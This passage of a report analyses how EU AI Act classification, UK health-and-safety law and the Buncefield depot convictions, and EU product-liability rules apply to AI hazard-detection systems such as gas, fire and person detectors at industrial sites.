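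Sites can avoid some of this through design. The Abu Dhabi supervisors used counts for each zone and shift to find the boundaries that people kept crossing, which can be done without recording names. Obscuring the video may also have little effect on accuracy. In the suspended-load benchmark, turning the footage into a cartoon or pixelating it left recall at 85.2%, and the cartoon version gave fewer false alarms, though blurring increased both missed hazards and false alarms. A site that wants to keep clear images for investigating accidents could limit who may open them and for what purpose, and agree those limits with the workforce before the cameras go live. EU law treats some AI monitoring of workers as high-risk, and stored alerts can become evidence in a civil claim, so the company also has legal reasons to settle these questions early.

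## EU law: when a hazard alert counts as a safety component

In the European Union, the duties attached to a hazard alert depend largely on whether the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classes the system behind it as high-risk. If it does, the provider (the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) must declare the system's accuracy, and the deployer (the company that uses it) must put competent people in charge of it. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744) changed the definition that decides many of these cases and postponed the high-risk duties.

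A hazard alert system can become high-risk by any of three routes.

| Route | Conditions | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated product | The system is a safety component of a product under one of the EU safety laws that the Act lists, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Critical infrastructure | The system is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | 2 December 2027 |
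| Managing workers | The system's purpose includes monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour | 2 December 2027 |

In a third-party conformity assessment, an independent organisation, called a notified body, checks the product before it goes on sale. Machinery falls under the product route, but separate duties now apply to it, as described below.

Many hazardous sites fall outside the infrastructure route. Oil is not among the listed supplies, so leak-detection software on a pipeline like Enbridge's Line 6B would not qualify. The alarms at a refinery like Milford Haven probably would not qualify either.

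### The amended definition

The original Act defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property, but did not define "safety function". The amended definition adds that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or to property. A system qualifies if it meets either the purpose test or the failure test.

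According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider determines a system's purpose through its instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales materials. A provider whose brochure promises fewer collisions would therefore struggle to rely on a contract that calls the system advisory.

The failure test applies whatever the AI's purpose. The Commission counts missed hazards, false alarms, late outputs and gradual drift as failures, as long as the danger is more than theoretical. In its draft's example, AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently is a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide to form, even though saving energy is not a safety function. AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its failure would mean a cold house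 or a higher bill.

The amendment also excludes systems used only for "non-safety related" aspects of convenience, quality control, automation, efficiency, performance or user assistance. Under the article itself, this exclusion doesn't seem to cover warning a driver about a person behind the truck, because that is safety-related assistance. A vendor who argues that such a warning is excluded as user assistance has more support in the regulation's preamble, where "non-safety related" seems to qualify only quality control, so that all user assistance appears to be excluded. But a preamble can't override an article. Another new paragraph also reverses the exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. That paragraph doesn't mention property, so a convenience feature that could only damage equipment may stay excluded.

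The Commission published its draft guidelines seven weeks before the amendment became law, so they quote the old definition. Their explanation of a safety function is almost identical to the wording that Parliament and the Council adopted, so most of their analysis should still apply. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have published one by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities are still expected to follow them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*.

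### A gas monitor in an explosive atmosphere

The Act's list of product laws includes ATEX, the EU directive on equipment for places where gas or dust could explode. One example of a safety component in the Commission's draft is an AI system that monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown.

A monitor that only alerts a control-room operator would probably also be a safety component. The draft's list of safety functions includes detecting situations that may lead to physical harm, and it does not require the system to act on what it detects. The failure test also supports this reading if the site relies on the monitor, because a missed leak can prevent a protective response.

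The monitor is high-risk only if the product also needs a third-party assessment, which under ATEX depends on where the product will be used. A notified body must assess electrical equipment intended for areas where an explosive atmosphere is present for long periods or is likely to occur occasionally. If an explosive atmosphere is unlikely and would last only a short time, the manufacturer can assess the equipment itself. The same detection model could therefore be high-risk in one product and not in another, although a missed hazard could kill someone in either case.

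### A fire alarm controller in a data centre

For critical infrastructure, the Commission reads "safety component" more narrowly. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the draft, the system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. An AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre meets this condition. It counts as high-risk even without a third-party assessment.

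The deployer must also be a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate directive on resilience. If only one of two data centres with the same controller has that status, the controller is high-risk only there. The provider may not know which customers are critical entities, because they don't have to disclose their designation. A customer can instead demand high-risk compliance in its procurement documents. A provider that sells to many data centres may find it simpler to build every controller to the high-risk requirements.

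The draft is less clear about whether a system that only detects fire would qualify as a safety component. It excludes patrol robots in heating plants that detect problems but can't intervene, and a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines where the existing safety systems work independently. But it includes software that detects anomalies in the data from critical electricity-grid functions, and its list of safety functions includes detecting situations that may directly lead to harm. A camera that detects smoke in a data centre and alerts a guard could be either included or excluded.

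If the robot example is the better guide, a provider could avoid the high-risk duties by removing the automatic response and leaving the decision to a person, even though that design is less protective. In the earlier calculation, requiring a typical person to confirm each alert cut the risk reduction factor from 20 to 6.9.

### A camera sold as an advisory aid

Suppose a vendor sells software that connects to a warehouse's existing cameras and warns when someone walks too close to a forklift. Although the contract calls it an advisory aid, its purpose is to prevent injuries, so it seems to pass the purpose test. But it also has to be a component of a regulated product or of critical infrastructure, and software connected to warehouse cameras is usually part of neither.

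EU radio equipment law, which is on the Act's list of product laws, covers wireless cameras. That alone does not make the camera high-risk, because under the amendment a third-party assessment does not count if the product needs it only for risks such as radio interference. If the vendor sells the camera as a safety component for the forklift, machinery law applies.

Even if the camera were part of a regulated product, the vendor might argue that it does not meet the failure test. The Commission defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, and the vendor could say that a worker whom the camera misses is in no more danger than if there were no camera. But a miss does increase the hazard if drivers look behind them less because they expect a warning. In the flight-simulator experiment, students with an aid overlooked far more of the events it failed to flag than students without one did.

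A system can more easily fall under the worker-management category by accident. A warning that appears in the cab and then disappears does not evaluate anyone, but a dashboard that ranks named workers by their violations almost certainly does. Stored clips that a supervisor may later use in a disciplinary case are less clear, and their classification depends heavily on what the vendor advertises them for.

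A vendor can't avoid this classification by adding human review. In its chapter on infrastructure, employment and other sensitive uses, the European Commission treats human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system's purpose is on the list. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but requiring a person to approve the output isn't enough to qualify. Systems that profile people, such as one that ranks workers, can't qualify either. Splitting the product into detection and scoring modules wouldn't avoid the classification, because the Commission would assess them together.

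An employer can also create a high-risk system itself by using a camera sold only for hazard warnings to score workers. The employer can then become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The vendor must normally hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Under the amended Act, however, the vendor is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of sale such as "not for worker evaluation" could therefore leave the employer responsible for a model it cannot fully document.

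Some duties still apply to a camera outside all three routes. Providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the amendment no longer requires them to ensure a sufficient level. The law also bans some uses, including most emotion recognition at work, which the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists as a prohibited practice.

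### Accuracy without a number

The amendment left Articles 14, 15 and 26 unchanged. These cover human oversight, accuracy and the duties of deployers.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy for any type of system. Article 9 requires providers to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit its purpose, which they choose themselves before testing.

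A declared accuracy figure can be correct but of little use to a buyer. A provider could truthfully describe the example monitor from the first section as 99.9% accurate, although fewer than one in a hundred of its alerts are true. Before signing a contract, a buyer should ask for the miss rate for each kind of hazard and the expected number of false alarms per day, because these are more informative.

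Functional-safety standards derive a failure limit from how much risk the protection has to remove. A provider could use such a limit to argue that its system's accuracy is appropriate. For example, if a site claims a risk reduction factor of 100 for a detector that shuts the plant down, a 5% miss rate can hardly be appropriate, because it limits the factor to 20.

### No duty to review every alert

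Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely. The oversight needed depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context.

Under the Act, a high-risk system can shut down a compressor automatically, without a person reviewing the alert first, as long as someone can oversee the system. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it. The Act has no equivalent rule for alerts about gas, fire or people near machines.

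The power to stop the system needs careful design when the system is itself a protection. Switching off a person detector while the robot arm keeps moving would be dangerous, so the safe way to stop the detector is to stop the arm as well. American mine law similarly requires methane monitors to stop their machine if the monitor develops a fault. The power to override also creates a risk, because a worker who can dismiss a stop with one button may get used to doing so. A provider could reduce this risk by requiring a check of the area first and recording each override.

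Telling people that automation bias exists is probably not enough to prevent it. In the gauge experiment, the students who stayed alert to missed failures knew what kind of error to expect. A specific warning such as "this camera often misses people who are crouching" would likewise probably help a supervisor more than a general warning against over-reliance.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Whoever oversees such a system would therefore need both the authority that the operator had at Marshall and the expertise that the analyst had.

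Deployers must also follow the instructions, monitor how the system performs, suspend it if it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. This duty is weaker than the consultation with unions that HSE's chief executive recommended for AI monitoring.

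The Act therefore gives the provider and the deployer separate duties. If a detector performs below the level stated in its instructions, the provider is primarily responsible. If the deployer installs the camera above a steam vent despite a warning in the instructions that steam blocks its view, the deployer has not followed them. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

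### What the European standards add so far

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words such as "appropriate" into criteria engineers can test. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the legal requirements they cover.

The Commission requested harmonised standards for the AI Act in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, later extended to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both dates. The first standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development that month, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that it updates as the law changes.

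Quality management concerns how a company organises and documents its work, so a company could have excellent procedures and still sell a detector that misses crouching workers. The unfinished drafts on accuracy and human oversight are more relevant to hazard alerts. Because they must cover recruitment software as well as gas monitors, they are more likely to explain how to choose and report a metric than to set a maximum miss rate. Numerical limits for safety functions will probably keep coming from functional-safety standards, including the unfinished ISO/IEC TS 22440.

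### Which systems can avoid the new dates

The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were delayed. The duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for infrastructure and worker management, and a year later for regulated products.

A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant new date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

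This exemption fits a lift controller better than a learned detector, which a provider may retrain several times a year. The amendment does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. If it does, a provider that finds its detector misses crouching workers could lose the exemption by retraining it to fix the fault, and would have a reason to leave the old model in service.

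### The separate path for machinery

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, has specific rules for safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how that behaviour may develop after the sale. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The manufacturer must also make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

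A notified body must assess any safety component with self-evolving behaviour, and the manufacturer cannot assess it alone. "Self-evolving behaviour" clearly covers a detector that keeps learning in the factory. It is less clear whether it covers a detector that the manufacturer trained and then froze, as ISO/IEC TR 5469 requires before a model enters service in a safety function.

The difference may matter little in practice. Devices that detect people near machinery are on another list in the regulation. Manufacturers can assess products on that list themselves only if they apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Current machinery standards don't fully cover learned detectors, so the manufacturer of a frozen detector would probably need a notified body as well. The Commission's draft also treats products on this list as high-risk even when the manufacturer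 can assess them itself.

The draft's example of a safety component in machinery is a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a stop or slows the robot. This is essentially the Fraunhofer detector. Such a system can still be high-risk, but most of the AI Act's duties have not applied to it directly since July 2026. The amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act's list where only the classification rule and a few other provisions apply, so Articles 14, 15 and 26 do not.

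To replace them, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight, as well as its rules on quality management, providers' logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI are available, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show they comply.

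### The dispute over moving machinery

In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council justify the move on the grounds that the two laws might overlap and that machinery is specialised enough to need its own approach. A manufacturer of a robot cell already has to assess crushing, electrical faults and control failures under machinery law. Including the AI detector in the same assessment avoids a second set of documents and the risk of conflicting requirements. The new requirements also have to provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, so in principle workers lose no protection.

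Another passage in the same preamble supports the opposite view. It says the Act's requirements address risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness, and complement product-safety law without duplicating it. It adds that manufacturers can already combine the two sets of risk and quality procedures. If so, the overlap was smaller than the case for the move suggests. A milder remedy was also available, since the Commission can exempt products such as lifts and pressure equipment from individual AI Act duties where product law gives equivalent protection.

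The move also makes protection depend on delegated acts that the Commission has yet to adopt. Without the move, the Act's duties would have applied to machinery automatically on 2 August 2028. If the delegated acts are late, machinery will have only its own rules on self-evolving behaviour, which may not cover a detector that doesn't change after deployment.

The delegated acts do not have to reflect Article 26, which sets out the duties of users, and the Machinery Regulation is mainly addressed to manufacturers, importers and distributors. As a result, a factory with an AI person detector beside a robot arm will have no duty under the AI Act to assign competent people to oversee it or to inform its workers, while a critical data centre with an AI fire alarm controller will have to do both. Supporters of the move can reply that EU workplace law already requires employers to train people who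 use machinery, and that an automatic stop needs less supervision than an alert. But someone still has to notice when the detector starts to miss people, and general machinery training is unlikely to teach that.

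## Buncefield: an alarm that did not sound and the companies convicted

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. If an AI alert failed at a British site, prosecutors would mostly rely on general safety duties from 1974 and on rules for major-hazard sites. They used both after the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead on 11 December 2005, when a petrol tank overflowed without setting off any of its alarms. Five companies were convicted, including the maker of a switch and the contractor that fitted it.

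The explosion injured more than 40 people and cost an estimated £1 billion or more, making it Britain's most expensive industrial accident, according to the Environment Agency's *Buncefield* (2025). Nobody died, largely because it happened early on a Sunday morning.

### A stuck gauge and a disabled switch

HSE and the Environment Agency jointly regulate major-hazard sites as the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Competent Authority. They published the underlying causes of the accident in *Buncefield* in 2011, after the criminal case had ended.

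Petrol began to flow into Tank 912, which could hold six million litres, at 6:50 p.m. on the Saturday. A gauge measured the level and sent the reading to a screen in the control room. Three alarms, set at different heights, depended on the same reading. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck below all three alarm levels while the tank kept filling.

A separate high-level switch near the top of the tank should then have sounded an alarm and closed the pipeline valves automatically. It did neither, and at 5:37 a.m. petrol started to spill from vents in the roof. Over the next 24 minutes more than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and passers-by saw the cloud and told staff. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour.

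The gauge had stuck 14 times in the previous 15 weeks. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle. At other times they called Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that maintained it, but nobody found the cause. None of the faults was recorded in the defect log, so the operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed.

The eight supervisors relied on the alarms to tell them when to stop filling a tank. Each used the alarms differently, and some occasionally let a tank fill past the highest of the three. Only one screen showed the tank levels, and that night the window for Tank 912 was behind several others. The supervisors had no flow reading for this pipeline, so they did not know that its flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. Because they distrusted the gauges, they kept an alarm clock in the control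 room to remind them that a tank was nearly full. A bulletin from IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, describes this as "a cry for help".

Later versions of the gauge software could raise an alarm when the level in a tank did not match the filling data. At 550 cubic metres an hour, the tank gained about 92,000 litres every ten minutes, so such a check could have exposed the stuck gauge long before the tank overflowed. To stop the flow, the supervisors would still have had to phone another terminal or use a call point on the neighbouring site, because nobody had ever connected the red emergency stop button on the screen.

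### How the test lever disabled the switch

As the tank filled, its floating lid rose until it lifted a hanging weight. This raised a magnet, which tripped the alarm switch. A lever on the outside let technicians raise the magnet by hand to test the alarm without filling the tank.

The lever had to be horizontal in normal use. It could also drop below horizontal, a position meant for switches that detect a low level. On Tank 912 that position served no purpose and disabled the switch.

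A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. On an earlier model from the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, a slot held the test handle in place and the padlock only added security. TAV later redesigned the switch without the slot, so only the padlock kept the lever from dropping, but it did not make this clear to its customers. Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and they fitted the switch without one in July 2004. Nobody at the depot knew the padlock mattered either.

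The routine test could therefore disable the switch. A technician raised the lever, heard the alarm and recorded a pass, but the lever could fall once released. In the first section, more frequent testing made a protection more reliable because each test found and cleared any fault, whereas here each test could create one. TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* told other sites to return the lever to its correct position after testing, and in June 2010 HSE extended the warning to more models.

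Tank 912 was supposed to have a monitored gauge and an independent shutdown, but the shutdown did not work and the gauge failed about once a week. No alarm sounded, so the usual assumption that a person responds correctly to nine alarms in ten did not apply.

### What each company did wrong

| Company and role | Offences | Main failings | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd (HOSL), the legal site operator | Failing to take all measures necessary to prevent a major accident (found guilty); pollution (pleaded guilty) | A board that did not scrutinise safety; containment walls that leaked | £1.45 million |
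| Total UK, HOSL's parent company, which ran the site day to day | Failing to protect employees and other people; pollution (pleaded guilty to all) | No proper system for filling tanks or following up faults; too little engineering support | £3.6 million |
| British Pipeline Agency, the pipeline operator, which also had tanks next door | Failing to take all measures necessary to prevent a major accident; pollution (pleaded guilty to both) | A containment wall that leaked fuel and firefighting water | £300,000 |
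| Motherwell Control Systems 2003, the installer and maintainer | Failing to protect people other than its employees (found guilty) | Fitted the switch without its padlock; did not investigate why the gauge kept sticking | £1,000 |
| TAV Engineering, the switch maker | Failing to protect people other than its employees (found guilty) | A design that a falling lever could disable; no clear warning about the padlock | £1,000 |

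The official report lists £1 million for each of Total's two safety offences, but SHP Online and PWE's *£9.5m Buncefield fines* (2010) both put the company's safety fines at £3 million, which fits the £5.35 million in fines overall. The companies also had to pay about £4.1 million in costs. Compensation claims were far larger, at a reported £750 million or more in The National Archives' *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors*.

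The £1,000 fines are probably a poor measure of how much TAV and Motherwell were to blame. By the time of sentencing, TAV was dormant and Motherwell was in liquidation, so neither could have paid much. An AI start-up might also close before its case comes to trial.

The depot's operator, HOSL, had a board but no employees and was owned by Total (60%) and Chevron (40%), according to IEMA (2010). The board met twice a year. A contractor wrote the safety report that the law required, and the board never scrutinised it. HOSL kept its legal duties as operator even though it let Total run the depot.

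One company's failing did not excuse another's. The COMAH Competent Authority accepted that Motherwell should have been able to rely on TAV for information about the padlock, but held that Motherwell's experienced staff should have known better. Those running the site should also have understood their own safety equipment instead of leaving that to contractors. Criminal courts hold each company responsible for its own breach, rather than dividing a fixed amount of blame between the defendants as a civil court may do with damages.

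### What the law asks, and who has to prove it

Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires employers to ensure the health and safety of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 requires them, with the same qualification, to run their business without exposing other people to risk. Breaching these duties is a crime, as Elliott and Appleby point out in an article on how safe is safe enough. Total admitted breaching both sections, and a jury found TAV and Motherwell guilty under section 3.

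A precaution can be physically possible without being reasonably practicable. Since the 1949 case *Edwards v National Coal Board*, courts have weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. A company may leave out a precaution only if that burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If the pin that TAV later added had cost £50 per switch, it would have paid for itself by preventing one explosion costing £1 billion for every 20 million switches.

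HOSL and British Pipeline Agency broke a 1999 regulation that required operators of major-hazard sites to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* keep that duty and also require operators to show the regulator that they have met it. According to SLR Consulting's *All measures necessary* (2023), this duty does not cover every measure that is technically possible.

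The burden of proof is also unusual for a criminal case. Once the prosecution proves that the company exposed people to a risk, section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires the company to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The government's reason, given in Parliament, was that a company with this duty should already have considered which precautions were practicable (Hansard, 1975).

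A company can be convicted under the Act even if nobody is hurt. In *Exolum Pipeline System LTD v Health And Safety Executive* (2024), the Court of Appeal considered a suspected leak on a high-pressure petrol pipeline. Exolum sent contractors to dig down to a repair clamp without first lowering the pressure. When its project manager reported a strong smell of fuel, the company told him to carry on. The clamp was only dripping, and Exolum argued that the danger had been hypothetical. The court disagreed, because "risk" in the Act means the possibility of danger and only chance had kept the leak small. It also held that whether a risk is foreseeable is an objective question, so it did not matter that senior managers had not expected a significant leak. The court upheld the conviction but cut the fine from £2.3 million to £1.5 million.

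A site could therefore break the law by relying on an AI detector with a serious blind spot, even before the detector missed anything.

### The same duties applied to a missed AI alert

HSE applies the 1974 Act to AI as it does to any other technology. It says in its 2026 statement that those who create a risk are best placed to control it. With an AI alert, several companies may each have created part of the risk.

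If a fuel depot used AI cameras to detect petrol vapour around its tanks, any of the following failings could mean that nobody receives a warning about a cloud like the one at Buncefield.

| Party | Failing | Closest parallel at Buncefield |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Knows from its tests that the model often misses vapour in fog, but leaves this out of the manual | TAV did not explain what the padlock was for |
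| Installer | Moves a camera to make room for a pipe and does not retest it | Motherwell fitted a switch it did not understand |
| Company running the site | Raises the alert threshold to quiet false alarms, without checking how many more clouds the system will miss | Total had no rules on when supervisors could fill past an alarm |
| Legal site operator | Approves a rota that leaves nobody watching the alert queue at night | HOSL's board delayed hiring another supervisor |

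The developer's legal position depends partly on what it sells. Section 6 of the Act applies to articles for use at work that more specific product laws don't cover. According to HSE, it requires suppliers to carry out the necessary testing and provide safety information, including later revisions. A developer that discovered the fog problem after the sale would have to tell its existing customers. An "article" is machinery, equipment, an appliance or a component of one, according to a guide from the law firm Pinsent Masons. A camera with a built-in model seems to qualify, but a model supplied only as a download might not. Falling outside section 6 may not protect the developer, because TAV was convicted under section 3, which covers how a company conducts its business whatever it sells.

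The installer may also have a duty under section 4. A contractor whose contract makes it responsible for the safety of equipment counts as controlling it, and must take reasonable steps to keep it safe for people who work on the site but are not its employees. Repeating the original acceptance test after moving the camera would be an obvious step.

Raising the detector's alarm threshold could reduce protection more than the people in the control room realise. If it cut false alarms from ten a day to one but raised the miss rate from 5% to 20%, the detector's risk reduction factor would fall from 20 to 5. At Buncefield, everyone in the control room could change the gauge system's alarm settings. Investigators criticised this, although they found no sign that it contributed to the accident. A depot could restrict who may change the threshold and record the reason for each change.

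Even if the model worked perfectly, an alert at 5:40 a.m. would be useless if nobody was there to read it until seven. Hiring a remote monitoring company would not transfer the operator's duty, just as HOSL could not pass its own duty to Total.

All four could be guilty over the same missed cloud. The developer's failure to mention fog would not excuse an operator that never asked about it, particularly at a depot where fog is common.

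### A miss with nothing broken

The comparison with AI alerts is weakest when everyone has done their job. The lever on Tank 912 was in the wrong position, and anyone who understood the switch could have seen and corrected this. A model that misses 5% of vapour clouds will do so even if the camera points the right way, the threshold is correct and someone is watching the queue, so investigators would find no fault like the missing padlock.

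A company could still be guilty even if no part was broken, because the offence is exposing people to a risk that it could reasonably have reduced. Much would depend on what else protected the site. If the depot also had gas detectors and a working high-level switch, no one may have committed a crime when the alert was missed. A depot that had removed its gas detectors to save money after buying the cameras would find it much harder to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

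It is also harder to decide what the developer of a learned detector should have disclosed. TAV could have explained the padlock in one sentence, but a developer may not know which scenes the detector fails to recognise until the detector fails. This is a poor excuse for not disclosing weaknesses that other researchers have already published, such as failing to detect people who crouch or are partly hidden, though it is a better one if reasonable testing would not have revealed the failure.

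Leaving the padlock off had no safety benefit, but raising an alert threshold can be the right decision because fewer false alarms may help staff respond to the real ones. A company that had measured the effect on both false alarms and missed hazards could defend a higher threshold in court even after a miss.

The Buncefield investigators could work out from the switch's design how it had failed, but a software vendor may have updated its model several times before a case reaches court. A company that can't show which version and threshold were running at the time of the accident, or how well they had performed in tests, would have little evidence to meet its burden of proof under section 40.

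## Civil claims over missed and false alerts: European and American law

The Buncefield fines punished companies, but an injured worker or a customer who has lost money has to bring a civil claim to be compensated. If a missed alert leads to an injury, both European and American law let the injured person claim against the maker of a defective product. A false alert usually costs a business money, and both systems leave most of that loss to contract.

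Suppose a chemical plant in the EU buys an AI gas detector in January 2027. The developer updates the model remotely. One night gas leaks from a compressor into a cloud of steam, and the model gives the leak a low score. No alert sounds, the gas ignites, and the fire burns a technician and destroys the compressor. Three months later the detector reports a leak that does not exist. The control-room operator shuts the plant down, as the written procedure requires, and it loses a day's production worth €300,000.

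### The technician's claim in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, even if they took all reasonable care. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. Older products stay under a 1985 directive. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product under that earlier law.

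Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The technician can sue the developer, any other company that built the model into the detector, and, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer. Researchers who released a free open-source model outside any business are not liable, but a company that builds their model into a commercial detector is liable for its defects.

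A plant that only uses a detector it bought is not a manufacturer, but one that trains a detector for itself can be, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.

National law determines whether the technician can also sue the employer. In Germany, statutory accident insurance pays for injuries at work and in most cases bars a claim against the employer unless the employer caused the injury intentionally. Where national law allows it, an insurer that has paid the technician can take over the claim against the developer.

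The technician has to prove that the detector was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it.

### Whether one missed leak is a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to do so. The preamble gives a smoke alarm as an example, and a gas detector is clearly the same kind of product.

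Not every miss is a defect, because a court considers other circumstances besides the failure to prevent damage. A developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a detector that never misses, and that this one catches 95% of leaks, as its manual states. The technician could reply that steam is common around compressors, so a detector that fails in steam is unsafe in ordinary use. The technician's argument seems stronger. According to the preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a warning about steam in the manual would not be a complete answer.

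A finding against one detector could also affect other customers. The preamble lets courts treat a product as defective without further proof if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Every copy of a model version is identical, so this idea seems to fit software even better than hardware. But the fact that a retrained model handles steam well does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

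Causation could be harder to prove. If the gas ignited four minutes after the leak began and the plant needed six minutes to respond, even an immediate alert would have come too late.

### Evidence and presumptions

A technician has no access to the model, so the directive requires courts to order disclosure once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The technician could ask for the model version, the alert threshold, the scores the model produced that night and the test results for steam. The developer may have to compile new documents and present them in an understandable form. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

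These rules apply only between the parties to the case. The plant may hold the most useful records, such as the alert log and the compressor's maintenance history. If the technician cannot sue the plant, national procedural law will determine whether the plant has to hand them over.

Courts must also presume certain facts, though the developer can rebut each presumption.

| What the technician shows | What the court presumes |
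|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence | The detector was defective |
| The detector broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The detector was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | The detector was defective |
| The detector was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

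A detector that stays silent while its sensor reads far above the alarm level has obviously malfunctioned. It is less clear that a low score for a leak hidden in steam is a malfunction, so the technician would probably rely on the last row. The preamble mentions machine learning as a reason proof may be too difficult. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes the case hard to prove.

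According to the preamble, the second row covers products without the logging required by EU or national law. Once the AI Act's logging duties apply, a high-risk system without the required logs could therefore be presumed defective, which gives developers a reason to keep records.

### Defences, updates and later learning

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. The developer of this detector cannot use that defence for a defect in software it controls, and being able to send updates counts as control. The developer is liable if an update in February made the model worse at detecting gas in steam, or if it failed to send an update needed to maintain safety. If it sent the update but the plant never installed it, the developer is not liable for the plant's failure to install it, but it could still be liable if the original model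 was defective.

Manufacturers also remain liable for harmful behaviour that a system learns after the sale. If the learning changes the system substantially, the preamble treats it as a new product from the date of the change. Claims normally expire ten years after a product goes on the market, so the change restarts that period. The change might also bring a detector sold before December 2026 under the new rules.

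Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the developer knew. The defence would hardly cover weaknesses that researchers have already published.

Another person's act or omission does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defect, so the developer could not reduce its liability to the technician by blaming a supervisor who raised the alert threshold or an operator who dismissed an earlier warning. The technician's own fault can reduce it. The developer could still argue that the detector had no defect and that the higher threshold alone caused the miss.

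### The false alert and the limits of product liability

The plant cannot use the directive to recover its €300,000. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property not used exclusively for business, or loss of data not used for professional purposes. Pure financial loss alone is not grounds for a claim.

| Loss | Claim under the directive? | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
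| The technician's burns and lost wages | Yes | Accident insurance |
| The technician's own phone, also used for work | Yes | National fault-based law |
| A neighbour's broken windows | Yes | National fault-based law |
| The plant's compressor | No, because the plant uses it only for business | Contract, fault-based law or insurance |
| The lost day of production | No, because the loss is purely financial | Mainly contract |
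| An ankle broken while evacuating for the false alert | Yes, if the false alert was due to a defect | Accident insurance |

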